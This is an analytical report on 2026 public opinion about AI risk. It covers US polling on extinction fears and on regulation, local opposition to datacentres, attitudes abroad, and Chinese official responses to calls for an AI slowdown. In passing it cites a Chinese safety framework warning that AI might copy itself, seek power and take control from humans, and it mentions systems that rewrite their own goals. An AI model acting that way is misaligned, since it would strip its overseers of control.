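No pollster appears to have repeated *The Argument*'s question after that month's warnings from Coxon and Amodei. The difference between 6 percent in June and 35 percent in October isn't evidence of a rise, because the second question allowed more answers.

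The autumn rankings give little sign that AI had displaced older concerns. *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* (Saad, 2026) reports a Gallup survey in which the economy, health care and the Iran war led voters' priorities. Thirty percent of registered voters rated the construction of datacentres extremely important to their vote for Congress, compared with 47 percent for the situation in Iran. The 30 percent are a substantial minority, though their reasons may have little to do with catastrophe. *Voters want the next Congress to focus on costs and Iran* (Sanders and Catalini, 2026) reports that when AP-NORC asked voters what the next Congress should treat as one of its highest priorities, about 80 percent chose lowering the cost of living and about 70 percent chose ending the war.

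The largest piece of evidence is the AP's survey of about 80,000 voters across all 50 states in the midterm elections on 3 November. About 40 percent called the economy the most important issue facing the country, and about 30 percent chose the state of democracy, according to PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026). The remaining 30 percent or so were split among all other issues, including health care, the war and any who chose AI. AI could still have decided a close local race, but it was not the main issue nationally.

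Opinions about the pace of AI hardly moved either. In February, 63 percent of adults said AI was advancing too quickly, according to the Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026). In late September, AP-NORC's figure was 64 percent. The comparison is rough, because 16 percent of Pew's respondents were unsure, while almost all of AP-NORC's gave an opinion. But if the summer's breach and September's warnings had changed many minds, AP-NORC's figure should have been clearly higher.

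Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* (2026) reports that the share of Americans who were angry about AI rose from 19 percent in late 2024 to 30 percent in August 2026. Angry people are more likely than uneasy people to vote or protest over an issue. But these Americans could be angry about lost jobs or schoolwork written by chatbots, so we can't attribute the rise to fear of extinction.

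### What people say they want

Most Americans want AI companies to slow down or temporarily stop. The Quinnipiac University Poll interviewed 1,202 adults between 24 and 27 September and gave them four options for what American AI companies should do. Thirty percent wanted companies to stop developing powerful AI systems until somebody can evaluate their safety, and 47 percent wanted them to slow down. The remaining 23 percent chose one of the other two options or gave no opinion.

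CBS News also found, a week earlier, that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it. That preference is close to Amodei's. CBS found people optimistic about scientific advances from AI too, which may be why they don't want to stop it.

Quinnipiac's option to stop is milder than it sounds. Evaluating a system's safety might take a few months, whereas proving it safe could take decades or be impossible. Some of the 30 percent may want little more than the 60-to-90-day wait that Amodei proposes.

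AP-NORC asked 2,140 adults in the same week about the pace of AI development. Sixty-four percent said it was too fast, 27 percent said about right and 8 percent said too slow. About 80 percent thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and almost as many said the same about protecting workers. Only about half said so about promoting innovation, and slightly fewer about competing with China.

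Support for rules is even broader than support for a slower pace. In the Quinnipiac poll, 74 percent thought it very important for the United States to establish guardrails for AI, and another 17 percent somewhat important. Some of this near-unanimity is due to the vagueness of "guardrails", which could mean labels on AI-generated pictures or a ban on superintelligence, so Jensen Huang and Amodei could both be in favour. Quinnipiac's question about independent safety standards is more informative because it specified who would be constrained and what might be lost. Eighty-six percent supported requiring AI companies to meet such standards even if this slowed development, and 9 percent were opposed.

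The Future of Life Institute's autumn 2025 survey deals most directly with superintelligence. Sixty-four percent of respondents said that nobody should develop superhuman AI until scientists agree it is safe and controllable, or that nobody should ever develop it. Only 5 percent wanted it developed as quickly as possible. For less powerful "expert-level" AI, 40 percent wanted a halt until developers had shown it was safe and controllable, and 17 percent wanted it never to exist.

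The institute campaigns on AI risk and organised the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause, so it had a stake in the answer. When it presented the results, it accused AI companies of hampering attempts to create meaningful safeguards. It also wrote the descriptions of superhuman and expert-level AI that respondents read before answering, and few people will say they want a technology before it is safe. But Quinnipiac, which doesn't campaign on AI, found a similar wish for restraint, so the institute's influence can't explain the general result. It more likely affected how drastic the preferred remedy looks.

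The Future of Life Institute also found that 64 percent supported an immediate pause on advanced AI until someone proves it safe, more than twice the 30 percent who told Quinnipiac they wanted companies to stop. The surveys were a year apart and worded differently, but much of the gap probably came from the options offered, since some people who support a pause may prefer a slowdown when they can choose one. In the institute's own survey, 73 percent also supported slow, heavily regulated development, so at least 37 percent must have supported both. They might want a pause first and slow progress afterwards, or they might favour anything that sounds cautious.

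### What happens to support when a rule has a price

A survey respondent can support a rule without giving anything up. In a real campaign, opponents would argue that the rule delays medical cures, raises costs or helps China, and politicians she trusts might tell her to oppose it. Support usually falls when people hear such arguments, so a poll that leaves them out will make a law look politically safer than it is.

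Some pollsters include a cost or a competing aim in their questions. *The Argument* found support for a jobs guarantee or a universal basic income if AI caused the problems people fear, but its editor, Jerusalem Demsas, pointed out that respondents hadn't thought through what either policy would involve. The trade-off is plainer in questions about the pace of AI. Axios' *Americans to business* (2025) describes a choice between developing AI slowly, even if that delays breakthroughs, and developing it quickly despite mistakes. In *Fox News Poll* (Balara, 2025), the choice was between careful development and rapid progress to stay ahead of countries like China.

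| Poll | Cautious option | Cost or competing aim in the question | For caution | Against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac University Poll, September 2026 | Independent safety standards | Slower development | 86% | 9% |
| Balara, December 2025 | Careful development | Staying ahead of countries like China | About 80% | About 20% |
| Axios, May 2025 | Slow development | Delayed breakthroughs | 77% | 23% |
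| Rutgers University, August 2026 | Strict regulation | Promoting innovation | 59% | 25% |

The majorities hold in all four cases, which counts against the idea that support collapses when a question mentions China or lost progress. But the drawbacks of caution are vague and the cautious options sound attractive. Axios's respondents could choose to get AI "right the first time", which few people would reject. A harder test would be to ask people whether they would accept a two-year delay to a treatment for their own illness.

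Support also shrinks as policies become more specific. In May 2026, a Fox News poll found broad agreement that AI needs regulation, but voters split 51 to 49 percent, largely along party lines, over coordinating with other countries. The deal with China that Lifland thinks the United States needs would require such coordination.

Partisan cues may prove stronger than arguments about cost. According to Rutgers University, Democrats and Republicans have swapped places since 2024 on which party has more confidence in AI. Control of the White House changed in between, and people often judge an issue by who is in charge of it, whereas nothing about the technology explains the reversal. By late September, 76 percent of Democrats and 54 percent of Republicans told AP-NORC that AI was developing too fast.

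More than half of Republican supporters wanted a slower pace, even though the interviews began only ten days after Trump's "hoax" remark. The Annenberg Public Policy Center also finds little partisan division on AI compared with almost every other issue. Matt Levendusky, a professor at the University of Pennsylvania, says the public is waiting to see what politicians will do. If he is right, a campaign by either party's leaders could still split the broad majority along party lines.

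These polls can't measure how much each argument would reduce support, because the pollsters asked different people different questions. A pollster could measure this with an experiment, asking 1,000 randomly chosen people a plain question about a proposed law and another 1,000 the same question with a sentence saying that China would not be bound by it. Chance alone would rarely produce a difference of more than about 4 points between the groups, so a larger one would show the effect of mentioning China. Other groups could read about a delayed medical treatment, or read that Trump or the Democratic leadership opposed the law.

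Public support also has less political effect because AI is a low priority for most voters. A politician who ignores the wishes of 86 percent of adults risks little if hardly any of them will change their vote over it. AI companies care a great deal about the wording of a law and can pay for lobbyists and campaigns. A smaller group of voters who would abandon a candidate over AI safety might have more influence than the current majority.

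### Why distrust of AI leaders matters for their warnings

In the Quinnipiac poll, 74 percent of adults had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, including 45 percent who had none. Another 21 percent had some trust, and 3 percent had a lot. This distrust predates the autumn's arguments. In April 2025, the Quinnipiac University Poll (2025) found that just 5 percent thought the people leading AI development represented their interests. In May 2026, CBS News found that 78 percent believed AI companies were seeking more power for themselves.

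Trust in businesses that use AI is also low. Gallup (2026) found that 27 percent of Americans trusted businesses to use AI responsibly, down from 31 percent in 2025 but more than in 2023 or 2024. The question covers every kind of company, so the answers may reflect people's views of a bank that uses AI to review loans as much as their views of OpenAI.

Many people who distrust AI executives still share the fear they express, rather than dismissing their warnings as marketing. In Quinnipiac's poll, 73 percent of respondents were concerned about human survival and 74 percent had little or no trust in AI leaders, so at least 47 percent must have felt both. Distrust may even add to the fear, because a dangerous technology is more frightening in the hands of people who seem to want power. A warning can also be more believable when it appears to hurt the person who gives it, as when a manufacturer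 admits that its own product is unsafe.

Distrust is a bigger obstacle for executives when they propose remedies than when they describe the danger. If OpenAI alone judged the safety cases Altman wants, they would depend on trust that most people withhold. People would also distrust a private agreement among companies to slow down, since it could easily look like a way to keep out competitors. Amodei's proposal for a law that lets the government block training depends less on his reputation, and it is closer to the independent standards that 86 percent support.

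The same warning would probably persuade more people if it came from scientists outside the industry. In the Future of Life Institute's (2025) survey, 69 percent said the sources they would trust most on AI safety included international bodies and researchers at universities and non-profits. The institute also asked who should determine how advanced AI develops, and technology companies came fourth, behind international scientific organisations, government regulators and independent scientific organisations.

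There is, however, more support for regulating AI than agreement on who should do it. Ortutay and Sanders report that 67 percent of adults disapproved of Trump's handling of AI, and that only about half of each party's supporters thought their own party would handle it better. Balara found that the voters who favoured careful development also had little agreement on who should be in charge of it.

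## Is opposition to datacentres a reaction to the dangers of AI?

Most Americans who oppose datacentres say they are worried about water, electricity and the effect on their town. At most about a quarter mention AI itself. People who dislike AI are more likely to oppose datacentres, but no published survey appears to have tested whether fear of extinction affects opposition.

### How many people are opposed

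In October 2026 about two thirds of Americans opposed new datacentres in the United States, and even more opposed them in their own communities, according to ABC News. Most other polls measure only views on local datacentres. Gallup's *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area* found that in March 71 percent opposed a datacentre in their area, while 53 percent opposed a nuclear power plant there. A survey of more than 3,200 adults for the UVA National Security Institute's *Data Center Opinion Project* (2026) put local opposition to datacentres at 65 percent.

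One large poll found less opposition. Milltown Partners, a consultancy that advises AI companies, surveyed 6,872 registered voters in May and found that 38 percent would support a datacentre near their home and only 34 percent would oppose it, according to Axios' *Data centers become the face of AI backlash* (2026). The remaining 28 percent took neither side, far more than in Gallup's poll. That doesn't fully explain the low opposition, because the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds* (2026) reported that 61 percent were opposed even though 25 percent were neutral.

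Opposition has grown quickly. Annenberg's 61 percent, from June and July, was 12 points higher than in February and March. The research service Heatmap Pro found voters evenly split in August 2025. Its later polls found 71 percent opposed after nine months, according to Gizmodo, and 75 percent by August 2026, according to TechRadar (2026). Opposition may have been higher at the start than Heatmap's first poll suggests, because Clark and Halsey (2026), of the California Institute of Technology, found more than 60 percent opposed in December 2025. Many people are also unsure about datacentres or unfamiliar with them, according to Kennedy (2026) in *Americans’ views of data centers have turned more negative*.

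### The reasons people give

In April Gallup asked opponents of datacentres to explain their position in their own words. The Washington Times (2026) gives most of the percentages. In July ARI, a group that campaigns for AI regulation, had the polling company Morning Consult show 2,202 registered voters a list of possible harms and ask how concerned they were about each (ARI, 2026).

| Reason | Opponents who raised it themselves (Gallup) | Voters concerned when asked (ARI) |
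|---|---|---|
| Use of water, energy and other resources | 50% | 74% (water) |
| Quality of life, including traffic and land use | 22% | Not listed |
| Living costs, including electricity bills | 20% | 77% (bills) |
| Pollution, including noise | 16% | 73% (noise) |
| Economic effects | 14% | 77% (taxpayer subsidies) |
| Negative views of AI in general | 14% | Not listed |

ARI's list doesn't show which reasons matter most, because every item scored between 73 and 77 percent. Gallup's question is better for this, since people had to think of the reasons themselves, but the order of its results isn't certain either. A Harvard poll found that concern about a community's quality of life mattered twice as much as electricity prices, even though two thirds of respondents expected prices to rise (Axios' *Electricity rates aren't top concern about data centers, poll shows* (2026)).

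Few opponents seem to think a datacentre will bring many jobs. *The Data Center Backlash is Not About Data Centers* (Cole, 2026) describes an experiment in which University of Virginia researchers asked 809 adults how they would feel about a new datacentre, warehouse, nuclear plant or landfill within ten miles of their home. Each person was randomly assigned one of the four. A third of those asked about a warehouse mentioned jobs, always favourably. Only 15 percent of those asked about a datacentre did, and a fifth of them were sceptical.

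Participants also rated datacentre developers as the most likely of the four kinds of builder to break promises and hurt a community to get ahead. Voters in Milltown's survey also expressed distrust of technology companies. Fifty-nine percent complained that the gains from AI would go mainly to companies, second to the 67 percent who cited energy bills, according to *Tech companies dealing with data center protests locally* (Bove, 2026).

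Gallup's 14 percent understates how many people mentioned AI, because another 13 percent raised specific worries about it. The two groups may overlap, so the true share lies between 14 and 27 percent, as the blogger Andy Masley points out. AI seems to matter to many more people when a survey asks about it directly. The UVA National Security Institute asked how far each of five factors, including AI development, had influenced people's judgement, and nearly 80 percent of opponents said that all five had. People readily agree that something influenced them, so AI's real importance probably lies between the two results.

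### Do people oppose datacentres because they fear AI?

Miquel Vila, the lead analyst at Data Center Watch, which tracks local disputes, told Bove that some people now see datacentres as "the embodiment of AI" and want to stop AI by stopping them. Surveys give this some support. Milltown found that attitudes to AI and large technology companies predicted opposition better than living near a datacentre (Redmond Channel Partner's *Survey Finds AI Skepticism Is Fueling Opposition to New Data Center Projects* (2026)). According to Public First's *The opposition to data centers* (2026), Americans who think AI is bad for society are considerably more opposed to datacentres. They are also more negative about other kinds of building, but the gap is much wider for datacentres.

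Only 8 percent of the opponents in Milltown's survey knew of a datacentre near their home. This is weaker evidence than it looks for Bove's conclusion that the opposition has become national, because people can object to a datacentre in their neighbourhood before one exists. Bove also reports that 8 percent of all respondents were sure they lived near one, so opponents were no different from anyone else in this respect.

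Masley, who thinks AI could be extremely dangerous, doubts that this danger is the main reason people oppose datacentres. He points out that opinions of AI have been fairly stable while opinions of datacentres have collapsed. Annenberg's results fit his argument. Over the four months when local opposition rose by 12 points, the share of people expecting AI to be bad for the country stayed at around 40 percent. Heavy users of AI were much more hopeful about it than people who never used it, but they were almost as likely to oppose a local datacentre (60 percent, compared with 64 percent of non-users).

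*The American People Really Hate Data Centers*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues instead that worries about physical harm can't be the real objection, because datacentres are now less popular than coal plants, which kill people nearby, and because evidence about costs and benefits changes few minds. Masley had cited a survey in which support seemed to jump once voters learned that a datacentre would recycle its water, but withdrew the point after a reader showed that he had misread the figure.

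Both sides may be partly right. A steady dislike of AI can't explain a sudden rise in opposition, but it can make people more willing to believe bad news about datacentres. Masley similarly suggests that people don't think well enough of AI to check whether the claims are true.

None of this is specifically about extinction. ABC asked the same people about extinction and datacentres in its October poll, so an analyst with the individual answers could check whether people who fear AI more are also more opposed to datacentres than others of the same party and age. Without that comparison, the two views could seem linked only because Democrats are more likely than Republicans both to see a high risk of extinction (40 to 24 percent) and to oppose a local datacentre (69 to 54 percent in Annenberg's survey).

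Party could explain only a small part of a large gap, though. If the parties are equally large and fear of AI has no effect on opposition within either of them, 63 percent of people who see a high risk would oppose a local datacentre, compared with 61 percent of everyone else. Party would then account for only about two points of a 15-point gap. Age probably couldn't explain much either, since concern about extinction hardly varies with age.

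### From proposal to standstill in Virginia

Developers proposed the Digital Gateway, a project of up to 37 datacentres on about 2,000 acres next to the Manassas Civil War battlefield in Prince William County, Virginia. Axios (2024) reported that opponents turned up in period costume and that the county board sat for 27 hours. The board approved the rezoning in December 2023. Residents sued, and in August 2025 a judge voided the approval because the county hadn't given proper public notice of the hearing. Sierra Club's *The Fight Over Data Centers* describes the project as "frozen in place" for now.

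The opponents won only provisionally, on a point of procedure. One of their leaders, Elena Schlossberg, objects to AI as well as to the site. She wants people to ask whether having ChatGPT choose a Netflix series is worth the damage. Her complaint is that AI is wasteful, not that it might kill everyone.

Other communities have fought over local harms. In June 2026 voters in Monterey Park, a left-leaning city in California, permanently banned datacentres to protect air, drinking water and public health, according to Spotlight PA (2026). In Box Elder County, Utah, where Trump won nearly 80 percent of the vote, conservatives are fighting a 40,000-acre project because of its tax breaks and its possible effect on the Great Salt Lake. *Data center developers face mounting resistance in the U.S* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that 90 percent of public comments at hundreds of local meetings were negative,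 mainly over water and power. That figure is a poor measure of general opinion, because people who are content with a project seldom go to a meeting to say so.

### How many projects have opponents stopped?

The most widely quoted counts come from Data Center Watch, a project of the AI security company 10a Labs. Its *Q1 2026* (2026) reports that local opposition blocked or delayed at least 75 projects worth about $130 billion in the first quarter of 2026, nearly as much as in the whole of 2025. *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (TechSpot, 2026) puts the second-quarter count at 45 projects worth $68 billion. For the third quarter, *Data center cancellations double* (McLaren, 2026) gives an estimate of $64 billion in halted investment.

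These totals count a project that opens six months late at its full value, just like one that never opens. The consultancy Exponent (2025) found that permits or changes in regulation had caused many of the delays in an earlier Data Center Watch report. It also found that several large projects listed as blocked had faced no local opposition. The companies behind them had each withdrawn a proposal and submitted a similar one nearby.

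Bans and pauses are easier to verify. By June, local officials had proposed more than 120 moratoria in 38 states, according to Bove. Seattle and Cleveland have paused new datacentres, New York has a statewide moratorium on the largest ones, and Texas has stopped issuing permits for large datacentres. According to Data Center Watch's *Briefing 09/24/2026* (2026), some governments now adopt restrictions before any developer has submitted a proposal.

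### Sanders, Trump and the campaign groups

Bernie Sanders, the left-wing senator from Vermont, has connected datacentres to the dangers of AI more directly than most politicians. In December 2025 he called for a national moratorium on new AI datacentres, and in March 2026 he and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed a bill to impose one until Congress passed safeguards. His main concerns are jobs and the power of billionaires, but he has also warned that people could lose control of superintelligent AI.

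A moratorium would give AI companies a strong reason to accept safeguards, because they couldn't expand in the United States without them. But it wouldn't stop them from training new models in the datacentres they already have, and better algorithms would keep making those models more capable.

People who want to control AI through computing power usually propose measures other than banning datacentres. For example, Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, wants computing caps that apply wherever the chips are. A county that rejects a datacentre can't control what the company does in the next county.

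Some groups are nevertheless trying to bring the two causes together. The AI Policy Institute's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Falls When AI Safety Guardrails are Attached* (2026) reports a June survey of 1,007 likely voters. Fifty-seven percent would keep out a datacentre with no AI-specific rules, but only 38 percent would keep out the same one with safety guardrails. The institute campaigns for such rules, and the word "guardrails" casts them in a favourable light. Even so, two thirds of the opposition remained. ARI, which also wants AI regulated, has left AI safety out of its "Data Center Bill of Rights", which covers affordable electricity, transparent agreements and a say in the process. In ARI's *National Tracking Poll #2607091* (2026), 73 percent of voters supported the proposal.

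Trump has treated opposition to AI and opposition to datacentres as one cause. On 14 September 2026, two days after Amodei called for a slower pace, he wrote that there was a "SICK conspiracy going on against AI and Data Centers" and that only China was happy about it (ABC7 Chicago, *Trump insists he's not downplaying AI risk*, 2026). He has also said that communities which refuse datacentres "want to end up being backwards and poor" (Uko, *Local opposition blocked $68 billion worth of data center projects*, 2026).

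A conspiracy is a poor explanation for the opposition to datacentres. Gallup found 71 percent opposed six months before Amodei published his essay, and Annenberg found 54 percent of Republicans opposed in the summer. Masley separately investigated Chinese influence and concluded that the backlash was almost entirely homegrown. Amodei and Altman, who want AI to advance more slowly, also run two of the companies that most need new datacentres.

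### Does local resistance slow AI down?

Datacentre construction has continued to grow so far, reaching a record in the first half of 2026, according to the property company CBRE (Vincent, 2026). Just 1.4 percent of capacity in the main markets was vacant. Atlanta overtook Northern Virginia in new construction. Resistance in Virginia may explain some of that shift, though developers also go where land is cheap and power is available.

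Moving a datacentre project is harder when a whole state bans construction, but state bans are difficult to enact. Maine's legislature passed a moratorium in April 2026, but Governor Janet Mills vetoed it and the House failed to override her. Researchers at the California Institute of Technology counted proposals for bans in at least 18 legislatures, many of them stuck in committee. They also found that states are more inclined to withdraw tax breaks and to make sure that residents don't pay for new power lines.

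Higher charges make datacentres more expensive without stopping them. Oregon requires sites using 20 megawatts or more to pay for their own share of the grid, and the state's largest power company has raised their bills by 30 percent, according to Tom's Hardware's *Polls reveal local utility hikes and noise drive US data center protests*.

Companies could also pay residents directly. The UVA National Security Institute asked people who didn't support a local datacentre how large a one-time tax rebate would change their minds, and the median answer was $10,000. Paying that to everyone in a median-sized county would cost $240 million, less than half a percent of the $50 billion or more that Huang says a one-gigawatt AI datacentre costs. If people kept their word, support would rise from about 17 to 59 percent. But 22 percent of the non-supporters wanted more than $1 million, and they are probably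 the most likely to sue.

Sightline Climate, a research company, estimated in February that 30 to 50 percent of the datacentre capacity due in 2026 might be late, according to Data Center Frontier's *Community Opposition Emerges as New Gatekeeper for AI Data Center Expansion*. Sightline blamed power shortages and permits as well as organised opposition, so local resistance accounts for only part of the expected delay.

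If computing capacity would otherwise double every year, and opponents permanently prevented a tenth of each year's additions, capacity would grow by 90 percent a year. It would reach eight times its present level in about three years and three months instead of three years. This three-month delay is about as long as the one Lifland expects from Amodei's proposed waiting period.

The effect on the most capable models would probably be smaller. Much of the world's AI computing power serves customers other than the frontier companies, which can outbid most of them when it is scarce. A shortage would therefore hit smaller businesses and universities first, while OpenAI and Anthropic paid more and kept training.

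## Do people and AI companies outside the United States see the danger differently?

Americans are among the people most uneasy about AI, along with Britons, Italians and Australians, while people in much of Asia are more hopeful. The share of people who expect a catastrophe is harder to compare across countries, because the large international surveys mostly cover AI in daily life. China's leaders say AI must stay under human control, but senior Chinese advisers reject the slowdown that Amodei and Altman want.

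### Unease about AI in daily life

Pew Research Center's *How People Around the World View AI* surveyed adults in 25 countries in spring 2025 about the growing use of AI in daily life. A median of 34 percent were more concerned than excited, 42 percent were equally concerned and excited, and 16 percent were more excited than concerned. About half were more concerned than excited in the United States, Italy, Australia, Brazil and Greece, compared with 16 percent in South Korea. Many of the other respondents were also concerned, since "equally concerned and excited" was the most common answer in 15 of the countries.

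The polling company Ipsos asks people whether products and services that use AI make them nervous and, separately, whether they make them excited. Across 32 countries in 2026, almost equal numbers were nervous and excited, and many were both, according to Ipsos' *Global Attitudes on AI 2026* (2026). Britain was an exception. Ipsos' *The British reserve* reports that 62 percent of people there were nervous and only 29 percent were excited, compared with an international average of 50 percent for nervousness. Stanford HAI's *Public Opinion* (2026) gives 52 percent for the year before, so the average has hardly changed.

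Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) places the countries of Southeast Asia among the most optimistic about AI. Their people also have the most trust in their own governments to regulate it. More than 80 percent of respondents in Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Singapore expect AI to change their lives profoundly within three to five years. Someone who expected a disaster would also give that answer, so Ipsos's question about benefits and drawbacks is a better measure of optimism.

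The University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG ran a still larger study in late 2024 and early 2025, with about 48,000 people in 47 countries. Overall, 46 percent were willing to trust AI, including 57 percent in emerging economies and 39 percent in advanced ones.

| Survey | Question | Most wary | Most positive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew, 2025 | More concerned than excited about AI in daily life | About 50% in the United States, Italy, Australia, Brazil and Greece | 16% in South Korea |
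| Ipsos, 2024 | AI products have more benefits than drawbacks | 36% agreed in the Netherlands, 39% in the United States | 83% agreed in China, 80% in Indonesia |
| Melbourne and KPMG, 2024–25 | Willing to trust AI | Finland and Japan among the lowest | Nigeria and India among the highest |

These surveys measure general unease, which is a poor guide to the fear of extinction. Pew found that women, older people and those who use the internet less were especially likely to be more concerned than excited about AI. But Americans' fear of extinction hardly differs between men and women, and in the early polls it was higher among frequent users of AI. Britain's 62 percent therefore doesn't show that Britons are unusually afraid of extinction.

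### British polls about superintelligence

In January 2025 YouGov asked British adults more direct questions for ControlAI, a group that campaigns against superintelligence. Sixty percent supported a ban on developing AI smarter than humans, and 87 percent supported a law requiring developers to prove their systems are safe before releasing them. Only 9 percent trusted the heads of technology companies to act in the public interest when they discuss regulation.

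The results resemble those of the Future of Life Institute's American survey later that year, in which 64 percent opposed developing superhuman AI, at least until scientists agree it is safe. Campaigners paid for both polls, and neither question mentioned any drawbacks of restricting AI. A person could also support a ban because she fears losing her job, so the 60 percent doesn't measure how many Britons expect a catastrophe.

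An experiment by Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi of the University of Zurich, published in 2025, comes closer to measuring that fear. They showed more than 10,000 people in Britain and the United States headlines about AI. Some read about catastrophe, others about present harms such as bias and misinformation, and others about benefits. Headlines about catastrophe made people more concerned about it, but they still worried more about present harms. Britons and Americans seem much alike in this respect.

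### Why countries are hard to compare

Ipsos interviews people online. In a rich country almost everyone can take part, but in a poorer one the sample contains too many people who are urban, educated and well off. Suppose half of a country's adults are online and 80 percent of them welcome AI, while only 50 percent of the other half do. An online poll would report 80 percent, but the true figure would be 65. Pew avoids some of this problem by using telephone and face-to-face interviews in many countries. But its American respondents mostly answer online, and people may admit to a worry more readily online than to an interviewer.

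People in some countries are also more inclined to agree with any statement a pollster reads out. Subtracting the percentage who say they are nervous from the percentage who say they are excited partly corrects for this. If respondents in a country agree 10 points too often with everything, both figures will be 10 points too high, and the errors cancel out. Britain scores 29 − 62 = −33, while the international average is close to zero, so the British do appear to be gloomier than most.

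Translation problems are harder to correct, because the English word "concerned" can mean frightened or merely attentive, and a translator has to choose. People also have different things in mind when they hear "AI". A student in Jakarta who uses it to learn English and an illustrator in London who has lost work to it can give different answers to the same question without disagreeing about the technology. People also differ in how many of the executives' warnings they encounter, since the executives mostly write in English for an American audience.

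### Chinese public opinion

People in China are among the most positive about AI in nearly every survey that includes them. In the communications firm Edelman's 2025 survey on trust, 72 percent of Chinese respondents trusted AI, compared with 32 percent of Americans. Pew's 25-country survey did not include China, so these results come mainly from online panels, which underrepresent rural and older people.

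Some respondents may also hesitate to criticise a technology that their government promotes. Political scientists have measured this kind of caution with list experiments. Each respondent sees a list of statements and reports how many she agrees with, but not which ones, so her own views stay private. A random half of the respondents get one extra, sensitive statement. If this half averages 2.6 and the other half averages 2.0, about 60 percent must agree with the sensitive statement.

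Erin Baggott Carter, Brett Carter and Stephen Schick used list experiments in China to measure support for the Communist Party. More than 90 percent of respondents expressed support when asked directly, but the list experiments produced estimates between 50 and 70 percent.

Criticising a chatbot is much less dangerous than criticising the party, so fear probably distorts survey answers about AI less than answers about the party. Even a 40-point correction would lower the Chinese share who see more benefits than drawbacks in AI from 83 to 43 percent, still slightly above the American 39. Chinese optimism is therefore probably real, though its size is uncertain. It is little evidence of how people in China see the risk of extinction, since people can welcome today's AI and still fear future systems.

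### What Chinese developers say and have signed

Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, has embraced superintelligence as a goal. At the company's annual conference in September 2025, he said that AI with human-level general abilities was certain to arrive and was only a starting point. He described three stages: AI first learns from people, then acts on their behalf, and finally improves itself and surpasses them. Amodei wants to slow down the last stage, but Wu presented it as an opportunity and announced more spending on datacentres.

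DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, seldom speaks in public. One of its senior researchers, Chen Deli, spoke at a conference in Wuzhen in November 2025 and was more worried than Wu. Chen was positive about the technology but expected it to harm society, because within 10 to 20 years it could take over most of the work people do. He mainly feared job losses rather than catastrophe, and he thought AI companies should defend society and warn people about the danger.

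Zhipu, a Beijing developer also known as Z.ai, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, alongside OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The signatories promised to define what level of risk would be intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risk below that level. In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including Alibaba, DeepSeek and Zhipu, signed domestic commitments on safety teams, testing and transparency. Both documents are voluntary, so they are weak evidence that a company would keep its promises if doing so became expensive. Anthropic withdrew such a promise in February 2026.

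The Future of Life Institute's December 2025 index gave a D to Zhipu, DeepSeek, Meta and Musk's xAI, and a D− to Alibaba. On that evidence, the Chinese companies were less careful than Anthropic or OpenAI but about as careful as the American companies Meta and xAI. The index relies heavily on what companies publish, so it may underrate a developer that shows its tests only to regulators. Chinese developers must pass a government security assessment before offering many generative AI services to the public, though officials use it largely to control political content.

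### Beijing's answer to Amodei

The Chinese government acknowledged the danger of losing control of AI before Amodei called for a slower pace. An official safety framework published in 2024 warned that AI might one day copy itself, seek power and try to take control from humans. In July 2026 Xi Jinping told a conference in Shanghai that AI must always remain under human control. *China sends fresh signal on global AI cooperation at WAIC* (Ma and Zhang, 2026) reports that in the same speech he urged countries to oppose "overstretching the national security concept". This criticised policies such as American limits on chip sales.

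In his September essay, Amodei asked for a slowdown and urged Washington not to sell China powerful chips or the equipment to make them. China's commerce ministry called the essay proof that the United States was pursuing "technological hegemony in AI", according to *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026). *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (The New Indian Express, 2026) reports that the foreign ministry also objected.

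Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology commentator, pointed out that Amodei wants China's cooperation while openly trying to widen the American lead. This describes Amodei's position fairly, although he would say that a larger lead gives America time to be careful. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University added that Anthropic competes with Chinese open-source models. The *Global Times*' *GT Economic Investigates* (2026) goes further and attributes the calls for a slowdown to a desire to keep control of the market. The *Global Times* is a state newspaper, so its articles are better evidence of the official line than of what Chinese engineers believe.

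Chinese advisers repeated the refusal, less angrily, at a forum in Hong Kong around the start of December. *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down* (Kanchwala, 2026) quotes Gao Wen, a member of China's national advisory committee on AI, as saying "Development is paramount." Gong Ke, who heads a Chinese institute for AI strategy, said that evidence and market forces should set the pace, not powerful people with vested interests. Karpf, a critic of Amodei, made a similar objection in the United States.

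Gao would still restrict systems that could exceed their original design limits or rewrite their own goals. Those could well include AI that builds its successors, which Amodei's proposed speed limit also targets. Gong wants the law to require companies to report incidents. The two sides are therefore closer on particular rules than on the word "slowdown".

### The incident hotline

At their summit in Washington in September 2026, Trump and Xi agreed to hold regular talks on AI and to set up a channel for telling each other about serious AI incidents. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that some people compared the channel to the "red telephone" of the Cold War. The White House and the Chinese State Council published nearly identical descriptions of the agreement, but the White House wrote "super intelligence" where the State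 Council wrote "AI" (*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026). The governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

The US and China have agreed to create the channel, but it is less clear how it would work, or whether it works yet. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) notes that neither government has said who would staff it, which incidents they must report or what should happen after an alert. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, expects the talks to cover shared testing methods, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also added pre-release checks of advanced models to the American agenda, but China's public summary didn't mention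 them.

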